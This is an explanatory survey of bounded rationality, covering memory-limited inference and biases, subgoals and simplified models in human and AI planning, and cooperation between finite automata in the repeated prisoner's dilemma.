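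### Sticky beliefs and first impressions

Wilson (2014) argued in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* that an agent that makes the best possible use of a small memory would show several biases that psychologists have found in people. The agent receives signals one at a time, and after each one there is the same small chance that it must make its only decision.

In a 2003 draft of the paper, Wilson proved how the best memory works when this chance is very small. The agent starts in the middle state and moves one state at a time in the direction of the signal. Once it reaches an end state, it ignores nearly all contrary signals, though it is still likely to cross from one end to the other before it has to decide. If signals differ in strength, it reacts only to the strongest kind on each side. An agent with only two states has no unreliable middle to avoid, so it believes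 the last signal.

Suppose an agent with five memory states sees two heads and then two tails. The heads take it to the top state, and it almost certainly ignores the tails. If the tails come first, it ends up in the bottom state. An ideal agent would be back at 50% in both cases. In a short series of signals, the first ones therefore have the most influence. In a very long series, the latest ones do, because the agent has moved back and forth so often that its starting point no longer matters.

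The agent is also overconfident at first. After one toss of heads, an ideal agent is 60% sure that the coin favours heads. The five-state agent is 69% sure, because it moves to a state that is right 69% of the time in the long run and can't tell that it has seen only one toss. After many tosses it is underconfident, because it can never be more than 83.5% sure. Wilson cites experiments in which people were also overconfident after a little weak evidence and too cautious after a lot of strong evidence.

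Two such agents can end up further apart in their beliefs after seeing the same evidence. In Wilson's example, two people with five memory states each read four studies on whether capital punishment deters crime. One starts a state below the middle, mildly doubting that it does, and the other starts a state above, mildly believing it. Each ignores any further studies after reaching the top or bottom state. The first study finds no deterrent effect, the next two find one, and the last finds none. The first study moves the doubter to the bottom, where she stays. The believer drops to the middle, climbs to the top after the next two studies, and stays there. Both are now more convinced than before, although the evidence was evenly balanced. Two studies on each side can arrive in six orders. In two of these, both people become more extreme. In the remaining four, one person becomes more extreme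 and the other returns to their starting state.

The example is based on a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same research to read. Nearly all the supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and the opponents became more convinced that it doesn't. Lord and colleagues thought that people interpreted the evidence to suit their views, and even took flaws in the opposing studies as support for their own side. Wilson's agent, by contrast, reads every study correctly but fails to act on some of them, so the model explains at most part of what psychologists call confirmation bias.

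The memory must also be extremely small. With 21 states, which take less than five bits to store, the lowest possible error for the coin is 0.03%. A person who has just read a few reports can surely remember more than five bits. The model is more plausible for weak evidence that arrives over years, such as impressions of a colleague. If the coin came up heads either 51% or 49% of the time, the agent would need 93 states to match its accuracy with ten states in the original problem.

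### When can a small memory match an ideal agent?

Unlike Wilson's agent, the one in Chatterjee and Hu's *Learning with Limited Memory* (2021) chooses when to decide, as in Wald's test with coloured balls. Someone who draws until one colour is ahead by three only has to remember the current lead, which has five possible values before she stops. If three is the best lead to wait for, five states are enough for her to match an ideal agent. A finite automaton can also be ideal if one signal settles the question, or if the strengths of the two signals form a ratio of whole numbers, such as when one red ball counts as much as two blue ones. Chatterjee and Hu proved that for almost any other ratio, no finite automaton can exactly match a sufficiently patient ideal agent.

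If the two signals are almost equally strong, the best small automaton treats them as exactly equal and cancels one against the other, as Benjamin Franklin advised a friend to do with a list of pros and cons. Chatterjee and Hu found that this can remain the best rule even when the agent gets more states. They call this rule stickiness, because the agent keeps the same rule when the strengths change slightly.

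Their agent also ignores evidence at random when its memory is too small and one signal is conclusive. Suppose an inspector is testing a machine, where one failure proves that it is faulty and each successful run makes her a little more confident that it is sound. She wants to see 20 successes before approving it but can keep track of only five stages. If she moves to the next stage after a random quarter of the successes, she approves a sound machine after 20 on average. Unlike Wilson's agent, she ignores evidence at every stage, not just when she is most confident.

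An agent that can't choose when to decide nearly always does worse with a fixed memory. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, proved that in Wilson's setting with two signals, no finite automaton matches the ideal agent unless one of the signals is conclusive. Hu also found that an almost conclusive signal can send the agent straight to an end state, which it then never leaves, whereas Wilson's agent moves one step at a time and always has some chance of leaving. Wilson fixed the strength of the signals and made the deadline very remote, while Hu fixed the chance of having to decide and made one signal very strong. The one-step rule therefore depends on the environment. Ignoring sufficiently weak signals was optimal in both cases.

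Stickiness also depends on the truth staying the same. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018), an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action that gains nothing and a risky one that gains 1 in good times and loses 1 in bad times. Times change with probability 0.1% per round, so the agent must avoid getting stuck. It reacts only to the strongest good and bad signals, and after playing safe it occasionally tries the risky action again. In simulations, an automaton with five states earned more than 0.4 per round, compared with a maximum average of 0.5 for an agent that always knew whether times were good or bad.

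Some problems take far more memory to solve than their answers take to store. Suppose a lamp is connected to some of 1,000 switches and is on whenever an odd number of the connected switches are on. You must find out which switches are connected by observing random settings of all the switches and whether the lamp is on. If you write down slightly more than 1,000 observations, which takes about a million bits, you can almost certainly solve for the answer, which takes only 1,000 bits. But a theorem of Ran Raz, which Berg and colleagues review, shows that anyone with less than 40,000 bits of memory needs at least 2<sup>40</sup> observations, about a trillion.

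### Do people behave like small automata?

Limits other than memory can also produce the biases in Wilson's model, so the biases alone don't show that memory is the cause. Halpern and colleagues derive first impressions and polarisation from the small effort of reading each piece of evidence. Their agent stops reading when another piece isn't worth the effort, and ignores everything that follows. If two such agents start with different beliefs, one may stop before the evidence starts to point the other way, while the second reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *On Second Thoughts*, Jehiel and Steiner derive confirmation bias from a limit on how much information an agent can take in before it must either decide or start again.

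An experimenter could separate the effects of memory from those of the effort of reading by keeping a running tally of the evidence for people. This should remove biases due to memory, but someone who finds the evidence tedious may still stop reading it. Help of this kind improved people's decisions in the experiments on simple repeated choices, but those experiments didn't test for polarisation.

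Liu and Halpern (2023) compared automata with people directly in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*. In their game, a poacher chooses a site to visit and a ranger chooses one to guard. Suppose there is a rhino at site A 80% of the time and at each of sites B and C 60% of the time, and the poacher loses 1 if the ranger catches him. If neither player can gain by changing plans, the poacher goes to A only 31% of the time, because the ranger guards it most. Someone who instead visits sites in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino, which psychologists call probability matching, goes to A 40% of the time.

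Liu and Halpern's automaton remembers a limited number of the ranger's visits, replaces old memories at random and chooses the site with the highest expected payoff. It played close to the ideal strategy with a large memory, but moved towards probability matching with a small one. Most people also matched probabilities when they played the poacher for 100 rounds on Amazon Mechanical Turk. People also avoided sites where the ranger had caught them. Giving such events extra weight often improved the automaton's results, so this habit may also be sensible.

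The match concerns how often people visited each site, and forgetting isn't the only thing that could produce it. Liu and Halpern point out that you would also expect probability matching from a poacher who assumes that the ranger moves without any strategy, and such a poacher could have a perfect memory.

### Does a long context remove the bound?

A language model can read everything in its context, the text available to it when it answers. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and models use such a record. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others do so half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them blocked in each round, and then says which one is different. People were right about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for an ideal player. GPT-5 mini, one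 of the best models tested, did about as well as people.

Extended reasoning mainly helped models draw the right conclusion from the evidence they had. It reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from trying the wrong buttons by only 3.0. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 picked had a 52% chance of being the right one, given what the model had seen, compared with 80% when it used extended reasoning. A record of 15 outcomes takes up almost no room in a model's context, so a shortage of memory is unlikely to explain the weaker result.

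A long context makes Hellman and Cover's limit negligible in a problem like the coin example. A model that writes down the lead of heads over tails with a sign and three digits can distinguish 1,999 values, and 21 states were enough for an error of 0.03%. The model is limited instead by how much of the stored evidence affects its answer.

Suppose the context contains 10,000 tosses of the coin. If the model misreads a random 20% of them, a coin that favours heads will seem to come up heads 56% of the time instead of 60%, and the model's answer will still almost certainly be right. But if the model bases its answer on only 25 random tosses, it is wrong 15% of the time, and with five tosses it is wrong 32% of the time. Independent reading errors average out over a long context, but the extra length doesn't help a model that uses only a small part of it.

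It also matters which part of the evidence the model uses. Guiomar and colleagues call an agent forgetful if it gives less weight to older evidence and stubborn if it gives less weight to newer evidence. If each toss counts about 10% less than the one after it, the agent is wrong about 18% of the time, however many tosses it has seen. That is close to the limit for an automaton with five states. But this agent always favours the latest tosses, which is the opposite of the first-impression bias Wilson describes. We can't predict from Wilson's theorem whether a language model will favour early or late evidence, because the theorem describes the best use of a few memory states and the model has far more.

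A model can be limited to a few memory states again when a task outgrows its context and it has to continue from a summary. A summary that records 5,312 heads in 9,000 tosses keeps everything the model needs, but if it records only that the coin probably favours heads, the model can't work out whether ten more tails should reverse that conclusion.

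## Why would a bounded planner use subgoals and simplified models?

An agent that plans ahead has to consider possible futures as well as past evidence, and the number of futures grows much faster. Suppose a pedestrian in a city of square blocks can go left, right or straight on at every corner. A walk of 12 blocks has 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, possible routes. A walk of 50 blocks has about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 23 million years. Computer scientists call this branching set of futures a search tree. If the pedestrian knows two landmarks that divide the 12-block walk into three legs of four blocks, she can plan each leg separately. Each leg has 81 possible routes, so she has only 243 to consider in total.

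The tree can make a problem look harder than it is, because different routes often lead to the same place. All 531,441 routes together touch at most 313 corners. Breadth-first search marks each corner when it first gets there and explores from it only once, so the two landmarks reduce the work only from 313 corners to 123. But this method needs memory for the marks, and a planner that remembers only its current route may explore from the same corner thousands of times.

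Planning can be much harder when an agent sees only part of its situation. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied problems in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. If the agent always sees which state it is in, it can find the best plan in polynomial time. If it sees the state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes all of NP and PP. Suppose the pedestrian is lost in fog and sees only whether each corner has a shop. Her best turn may depend on everything she has seen so far, and after 50 corners there are 2<sup>50</sup> possible records, about 10<sup>15</sup>. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even if she considers only plans short enough to write down, calculating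 the value of one is at least as hard as every problem in PP.

A planner that can see the whole city can still face too many states when each state has many parts. If the city has 20 gates that open and close during the walk, a state consists of a corner and whether each gate is open, so 313 corners become about 328 million states. Ignoring 15 of the gates reduces that to about 10,000.

### When subgoals help

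A lock with 12 dials of three positions each has 531,441 combinations. If it gives no feedback until every dial is right, dividing the dials into groups of four doesn't help. If it clicks whenever a group of four is right, an agent can solve each group separately in at most 81 tries, or 243 in total. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dials, so with enough dials any bounded agent has to leave most combinations of either lock untried. But subgoals help only if the lock signals when a group is right.

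Subgoals can also lead to a longer route, because the shortest one may not pass through them. Suppose the shortest route is 12 blocks and the one past the landmarks is 14, in legs of five, five and four. The pedestrian then has 567 routes to consider across the three legs. At one a second, she plans for about nine minutes instead of six days and walks two blocks further. A delivery firm that will drive the route every day for years may prefer the longer search.

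Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, use this trade-off to score possible subgoals. For each journey the agent might make, they add the length of the route to the time the search takes, then average the totals. The best subgoals are those with the lowest average. Which ones are best depends on how the agent searches, and some agents should have none. For example, a planner that wanders at random until it hits the goal does worse with a subgoal halfway, because it might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through that point.

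To test the theory, Correa and colleagues had 806 people each learn one of 30 networks of eight places. The places were shown as icons in random positions on a circle, and during a journey people saw only the connections from their current place. After 30 longer journeys mixed with short ones, they said where they would stop on the way for ten journeys, and which place they would set as a subgoal. Among the theories that derive subgoals from a purpose they serve, the one based on search time predicted the answers best, if it assumed a search method that uses little memory. The simple rule of picking the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes predicted them even better.

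People may need such a rule because finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than planning the journey without them. The effort is worthwhile only if the agent uses the same subgoals for many journeys or can guess them with little computation. Picking the place they have visited most would take little computation, but it predicted people's answers less well.

The experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they use subgoals to plan. The instructions suggested that subgoals might help. When several routes were equally short, 75% of the routes people took went through the subgoal they later named, compared with 71% expected by chance. People who more often named subgoals took shorter routes, though they weren't measurably faster.

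Subgoals can also help an agent that can't see well. In poor visibility, mountaineers deliberately head to one side of their destination, so that when they reach a stream or path that runs past it, they know which way to turn. *A space of goals* treats this technique, called aiming off, as a subgoal that reduces the information needed to follow the route.

### Which futures to examine

Some of Correa's co-authors had earlier used mouse clicks to observe how people plan. In their first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each of 16 points in the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10. People could uncover a point by clicking on it, but each click meant a three-second wait, and they had to work outwards from the spider. The researchers calculated the best clicking strategy from the value of computation. In this web, it mostly meant continuing along whichever path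 looked best so far. People did this with 82% of their clicks, compared with 52% for random clicking, and they earned only 0.9 points a round less than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks.

The researchers then varied where the large gains and losses were. When these came at the first step, people tended to compare the first steps of several paths. When they came at the end, people tended to follow one path to the end before looking at another. In a third experiment, where people could click anywhere, they were most likely to look at the end first if the largest amounts were there. An agent that can examine only a few futures should therefore look wherever the outcomes differ most, even if that is far ahead.

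The theory doesn't explain people's habit of uncovering points in order. When the amounts were equally large everywhere, they uncovered the preceding point first 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best strategy, though they did only slightly worse as a result. Everything they uncovered stayed in view, so the task hardly tested their memory. People look less far ahead in quick sequences of movements. *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences* puts the limit at about three or four movements, probably with less preparation for the later ones.

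### Leaving things off the map

A planner can also shrink the problem itself. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a mental map c that shows only some of the obstacles in their way. They give each map the value

VOR(c) = U(π<sub>c</sub>) − |c|

where π<sub>c</sub> is the best plan according to the map, U(π<sub>c</sub>) is how well that plan does in the real world, and |c| is the number of obstacles on the map. Each step costs 1 in their mazes, so an obstacle belongs on the map only if including it saves more than one step. Whether it does depends on the plan. An obstacle far from the best route can matter if it blocks a tempting alternative, while one close to the route may not matter at all.

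In the first experiment, 161 people found their way through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicts people will include in their mental map. In another experiment, some of the important obstacles were far from the best route, and 78 people had to say which of two obstacles they had seen. They again remembered the relevant ones better. Ho and colleagues also tested people who saw the same mazes without planning a route, and others who followed a marked trail along somebody else's route. What these people remembered could not fully account for the result, so planning itself seems to have affected what people noticed.

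To find the best map, Ho and colleagues use a program that plans with each of the 128 possible sets of obstacles, which takes far more computation than planning once with all seven obstacles. They don't suggest that people do this, and they leave open how people find good maps.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The planner starts with an almost empty map, simulates moving towards the goal, and adds an obstacle only when the simulated path is about to hit it. It may later drop obstacles it no longer needs. It never compares maps, so it can miss an obstacle that matters only for a route it hasn't simulated.

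In two of Ho and colleagues' experiments, people had to move the mouse over a hidden obstacle to see it. The just-in-time planner was better than the best-map theory at predicting which obstacles they would uncover, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 against 0.65 and 0.74. The two were about equally good at predicting what people remembered in another experiment. People's maps may therefore be simple because people looked up only what they needed, without weighing the value of each obstacle.

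This method suits the mazes because obstacles matter only when they are close to the path, and because people can look at the maze again at any time. It would work less well for someone planning a chess attack that a distant bishop can stop. The best way to simplify also depends on which resource is scarce. In simulations by Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, the just-in-time planner did best under most combinations of penalties, but a planner that kept every obstacle on its map did best when computation was penalised heavily and holding obstacles in mind was penalised lightly.

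A simplified model can be dangerous if it leaves out the wrong thing. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies Ho and colleagues' theory to driving. A driver who considers only the car she is overtaking may hit another one in the passing lane.

### Abstraction without a search tree

A limit on information can lead to simplification even when there is nothing to search. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) describes a shop that recommends a second product after each purchase. The ideal recommendation, such as a sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3. The best-seller in the same category, such as computers, is worth 2.2, and the best-seller in a broader group, such as electrical goods, 1.6.

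Suppose there are 12 equally likely purchases, in four categories of three and two broad groups. A shop that tailors every recommendation uses log<sub>2</sub> 12, or 3.6, bits of information about the purchase. One that goes by category uses 2 bits, and one that goes by group uses 1. A shop that always recommends the same group's best-seller uses none and earns 0.8 on average. These are the results after paying for the information:

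| Recommendation depends on | 0.40 per bit | 0.55 per bit | 0.70 per bit | 0.90 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact purchase | **1.57** | 1.03 | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Category | 1.40 | **1.10** | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Broad group | 1.20 | 1.05 | **0.90** | 0.70 |
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

As the penalty for each unit of information rises, the shop treats more purchases as the same. Genewein and colleagues found similar levels of grouping, with sharp transitions between them, when they calculated the best policy for their version of the shop, which may also choose partly at random. The levels depend on the payoffs as well as the penalty. If a category's best-seller were worth 2 instead of 2.2, going by category would never be the best of the four rules, and the shop would switch directly from distinguishing exact purchases to using broad groups.

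An agent's perception can become coarser for the same reason. In another example from Genewein and colleagues, a predator should flee from every large animal, so it gains nothing by telling them apart. It does benefit from distinguishing the small animals, which call for different ways of hunting, and does so when it has plenty of capacity. When capacity is scarce, it distinguishes only whether an animal is prey or a threat.

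### Do AI agents plan like this?

Many AI agents use subgoals because people design or instruct them to. According to the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), robots and agents that operate computers divide long tasks into subgoals because the choices multiply. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the prompt defines several kinds of planning, including a hierarchy of subgoals, and instructs the agent to pick one. An agent that follows such instructions is poor evidence of what bounded planners do without them.

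An agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, is better evidence. It learned from rewards and had no built-in planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it nevertheless forms plans internally, and that altering these plans changes its moves. The agent also does better when it gets extra time to compute. Its method resembles searching from the start and the goal at once, which can save a lot of work. With three choices at each step, two six-step trees have 1,458 paths in total, while one twelve-step tree has 531,441.

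Language models sometimes plan a few words ahead without being prompted to. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In models that plan, an internal representation of an upcoming word such as "accountant" leads them to write "an" instead of "a". Larger models did this better, but even they seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

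Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that, at the end of the first line, the internal states of models in three families also contained information about the coming rhyme. But when they intervened on those states, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used that information to choose its next words.

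In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed search trees from 9,696 reasoning traces that 14 language models produced while playing four-in-a-row on a 36-square board. The models looked an average of 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for people in earlier research. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no significant difference after controlling for the number of first moves considered.

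A rule that evaluates each position right after the model's own move also fitted the models' choices better than a rule that uses the whole tree. Chen, Li and colleagues then edited the reasoning traces of three models. Deleting all the reasoning about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5% of cases, and restoring the deeper look-ahead made almost no further difference.

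The comparison with people is loose because the models' search depth was measured from their traces, while people's was estimated by fitting a theory to their moves. The traces also come from open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which newer models now outperform. None of these experiments tested whether AI agents ignore irrelevant details of a task, as people did in the mazes.

Ignoring deep look-ahead may be sensible for a model that loses track of the board. If it tracks each move correctly 90% of the time, it will have the right board after five moves only 59% of the time. Chen, Li and colleagues also suggest that models keep writing useless look-ahead because they aren't penalised for it, and that they may be unable to carry information from deep in the tree back to the first move. To test whether the problem is losing track of the board or failing to carry information back, an experimenter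 could show the model the correct board after every move it considers. If the problem is losing track, the model's choices should then start to depend on the deeper moves.

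## What changes when bounded agents play against each other?

An opponent in a game, unlike a fixed environment, reacts to a player's plans. One player's limits therefore change what it is sensible for the other to do, and sometimes both do better because of them. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so ideal agents defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

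Playing 100 rounds doesn't help ideal agents if they know the number in advance. Neither player can be punished for defecting in round 100, because no round follows it, so both defect. Cooperating in round 99 therefore earns no reward in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. This reasoning, called backward induction, continues back to round 1, and each player ends up with 100 points instead of the 300 they would get if both always cooperated.

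### Too few states to count the rounds

Suppose each player must use a finite automaton with between 2 and 99 memory states to play the game. Both can choose tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. It needs two states, and two such automata cooperate in all 100 rounds, earning 300 points each. The only plan that does better against tit for tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301 points. But that takes 100 states. The automaton must be in a different state in each of the first 99 rounds, because if it returned to an earlier state while the opponent kept cooperating, it would repeat the same cooperative moves and never defect. Defecting earlier doesn't help either. For example, defecting in both of the last two rounds earns 5 points in those rounds, while cooperating in both earns 6.

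Neither player can gain by changing only their own automaton, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* gives the same result for n rounds and automata with 2 to n − 1 states.

Abraham Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that the limit on memory can be much looser. According to his *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, a long enough game of T rounds has an equilibrium with average payoffs within 0.1 of full cooperation even if the automata have as many as T<sup>10</sup> states. Such automata could count the rounds, so the players' strategies must use enough states for other tasks that too few remain for counting.

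Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis (1994) sustained cooperation between automata by filling their memory with "business cards". Each player's card is a random sequence of moves that it plays at the start and the other must memorise. After some rounds that even out the scores, long stretches of cooperation alternate with short tests in which both players play back a combination of the two cards. If a player fails a test, the other defects for the rest of the game. An automaton that stores the cards has too few states left to work out when the game is about to end.

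Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that nearly full cooperation remains possible as long as the number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds. Neyman later showed that only the smaller automaton has to meet this condition. With exponentially many states, the limit no longer restricts which strategies the players can use. In a 100-round game, 2<sup>100</sup> − 1 states are enough to carry out any strategy, with one state for every sequence of moves the opponent may have made so far. The players then defect in every round, as they would without a limit.

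These limits look much tighter when memory is measured in bits. An automaton needs 100 states to count 100 rounds, but a computer can store the count in seven bits. In a ten-round game, ten bits are enough to carry out any strategy. The theorems therefore apply to very small memories or very long games.

Cooperation can also arise with bounded players other than automata. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* cites a result that players using general computer programs can sustain cooperation exactly when the shortest program for one player's strategy is much shorter than the number of rounds. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) reports an equilibrium in which players cooperate in almost all rounds when one uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a simple model of a neuron.

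In all these cases, however, the bound makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two automata that always defect are still an equilibrium, whatever their size. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that the business-card method works by using up the machine's capacity on a complicated pattern, which breaks down if players sometimes make or observe a wrong move.

### When each state has a price

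A preference for using less memory can have the opposite effect from a limit on memory. In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein considered players who repeat a game forever, care first about their average payoff, and choose the automaton with fewer states if two earn the same. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, explains how this undermines a simple threat. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Neither ever uses the state that punishes defection, so one player drops it and always cooperates. The other can then defect every time and earn 4.

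Players can keep the threat of punishment in their strategies if they have to use it. In one equilibrium, both defect in the first round, which shows that they can punish, and then cooperate forever. If one later defects, the other defects until both defect in the same round. Against this automaton, always defecting earns an average of 2.5 and always cooperating earns nothing, while playing the equilibrium strategy earns 3. Rubinstein (1986) had ruled out cooperation by also requiring that players keep using every state, which excludes a state used only to defect in the first round.

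Even with such opening moves, a penalty for each state rules out many agreements. Suppose the players alternate between both cooperating and only the first player defecting, for average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. The second player cooperates in every round, so she can use fewer states by no longer tracking which of the two rounds it is. But then she can't tell when he defects out of turn, so he can defect every time. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein proved in 1988 that in equilibrium each move by one player must always be paired with one particular move by the other. The players can combine rounds where both cooperate with rounds where both defect, or they can take turns defecting, but they can't mix the two patterns in their regular cycle.

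This result depends on how the model penalises extra states. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that if each state deducts a small amount from a player's payoff and players may pick their automata at random, equilibria can again produce every pair of average payoffs that the moves allow and that gives both players more than 1. A player can then save states by using some of them for two purposes. The opponent could exploit those states if he knew which they were, but finding out would take a larger automaton, and the penalty for its extra states would exceed the gain.

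Penalising players for using memory can also sustain cooperation in a game with a known end. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let players choose any program and subtract points for the resources it uses. Their version of tit for tat needs no memory, because each player sees the other's last move. Counting the rounds does need memory, and it helps only at the end, when a player can gain 2 points by defecting in the last round. If players value each round 5% less than the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01 points after 100 rounds. Any larger penalty for memory makes tit for tat an equilibrium. If only one player is penalised for memory, the other cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects.

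But this depends on there being no penalty for using tit for tat. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* describes simulations in which automata evolved to cooperate, but stopped doing so when they were penalised for each state they had. A penalty for switching between states did not harm cooperation. This makes sense for tit for tat, which has one more state than an automaton that always cooperates, but never switches states while both players cooperate.

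### Games with no equilibrium

Every ordinary game with finitely many players and moves has a Nash equilibrium if players can choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, both play each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass show that there may be no equilibrium if computation lowers a player's payoff and choosing at random takes more computation than always playing the same move. If your opponent mixes the moves equally, always playing rock wins just as often as mixing and takes less computation. If your opponent favours one move, you should always play the move that beats it. So neither player randomises, but when both play fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching.

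Even with free coin tosses, a player with limited time can't choose each move with probability exactly one third, because the probabilities after n tosses are multiples of 1/2<sup>n</sup>. But after a few dozen tosses, an opponent could gain almost nothing from the remaining imbalance. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and the players choose from finitely many programs.

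A player whose opponent has limited computing power only needs to be unpredictable to that opponent. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players switch the side they serve to more often than they would if they chose at random. Halpern and Pass suggest that this switching may be unpredictable enough, because the receiver would lose concentration by trying to work out the pattern. They also admit that a theorist who can freely assume how much effort each computation takes can make any computable behaviour an equilibrium. Their explanation is therefore only as strong as the independent evidence about that effort.

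### Can players find an equilibrium?

Even when an equilibrium exists, players have to find it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of the following kind. A building has 2<sup>100</sup> rooms connected by one-way doors. Each room has at most one entrance and one exit, and you can quickly work out where they lead. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. You can never return to a room, because it would need an extra entrance, so if you keep walking you must reach a dead end. The task is to find that dead end or either end of any other path. The walk may take nearly 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every building.

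Computer scientists believe that finding an equilibrium is intractable, although this is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The first hardness proof needed games with four players, and Chen and Deng extended it to two, as Yue and Mengrui recount in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. Some problems about games are hard even without such a conjecture. If a short program calculates the payoffs of a very large game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, deciding whether a player can expect at least a given amount takes exponential time in the worst case, a result the University of Illinois slides credit to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis.

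If the conjecture is true, no realistic process of learning or bargaining leads players to an equilibrium quickly in every game. If one did, a computer could simulate the process to find equilibria quickly. An economist who predicts that bounded players will be in equilibrium in a large game therefore needs a reason to think that game is easy to solve. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is easy to solve, since backward induction takes only a few sentences to explain, so the difficulty of computing equilibria in general can't be why people cooperate in it.

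### Reaching agreement

Some results about ideal agents hold much better for bounded agents. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two honest agents who start from the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson asked how long the agents would have to talk to reach agreement.

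Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of the probability that a bridge is safe, and each learns from what the other says. An estimate based on more information varies more from case to case, so its average square is larger. Each announcement raises this average by the average squared gap between the speaker's estimate and the listener's new one. Since the average can't exceed 1, large gaps can't persist for long. Alice and Bob need at most about 1/(δε²) announcements to be within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. For a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95% probability, that is about 2,000 announcements, however many relevant facts they know. Aaronson showed that a few bits per announcement are enough.

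Although the conversation is short, the computation behind it may be long. Aaronson also gave a method by which agents with limited computing power can imitate such a conversation, provided they can draw random samples from their beliefs. Its running time doesn't grow exponentially with how much they know, but it does grow exponentially with 1/ε<sup>6</sup>, which is a million when ε is 0.1. Approximate agreement is therefore easy to reach with limited communication, but possible only in principle with limited computation. It also requires honesty, and players in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to be dishonest.

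### How people play when they know the end

People often cooperate for most of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and defect near the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one. With practice, people settled on threshold strategies, cooperating until a certain round as long as their partner did, then defecting. As they played more games, that round moved earlier, as backward induction would suggest, but slowly.

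People also cooperate more at the start of longer games, where cooperation is worth more because there are more rounds in which to benefit from it. When Embrey and colleagues changed the length of the game but held the value of cooperation constant, about as many people cooperated in the first round of longer games as in shorter ones. This is good evidence against the explanation many researchers had given, that people cooperate more in longer games because it is harder to reason backwards through more rounds.

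*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, with new partners for each game, to test whether cooperation would eventually disappear. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then its timing levelled off. About 60% of the players had started defecting in earlier and earlier rounds. The other 36 kept cooperating until their partner defected, even though they earned less. In a survey afterwards, 38 people said they had deliberately resisted defecting first.

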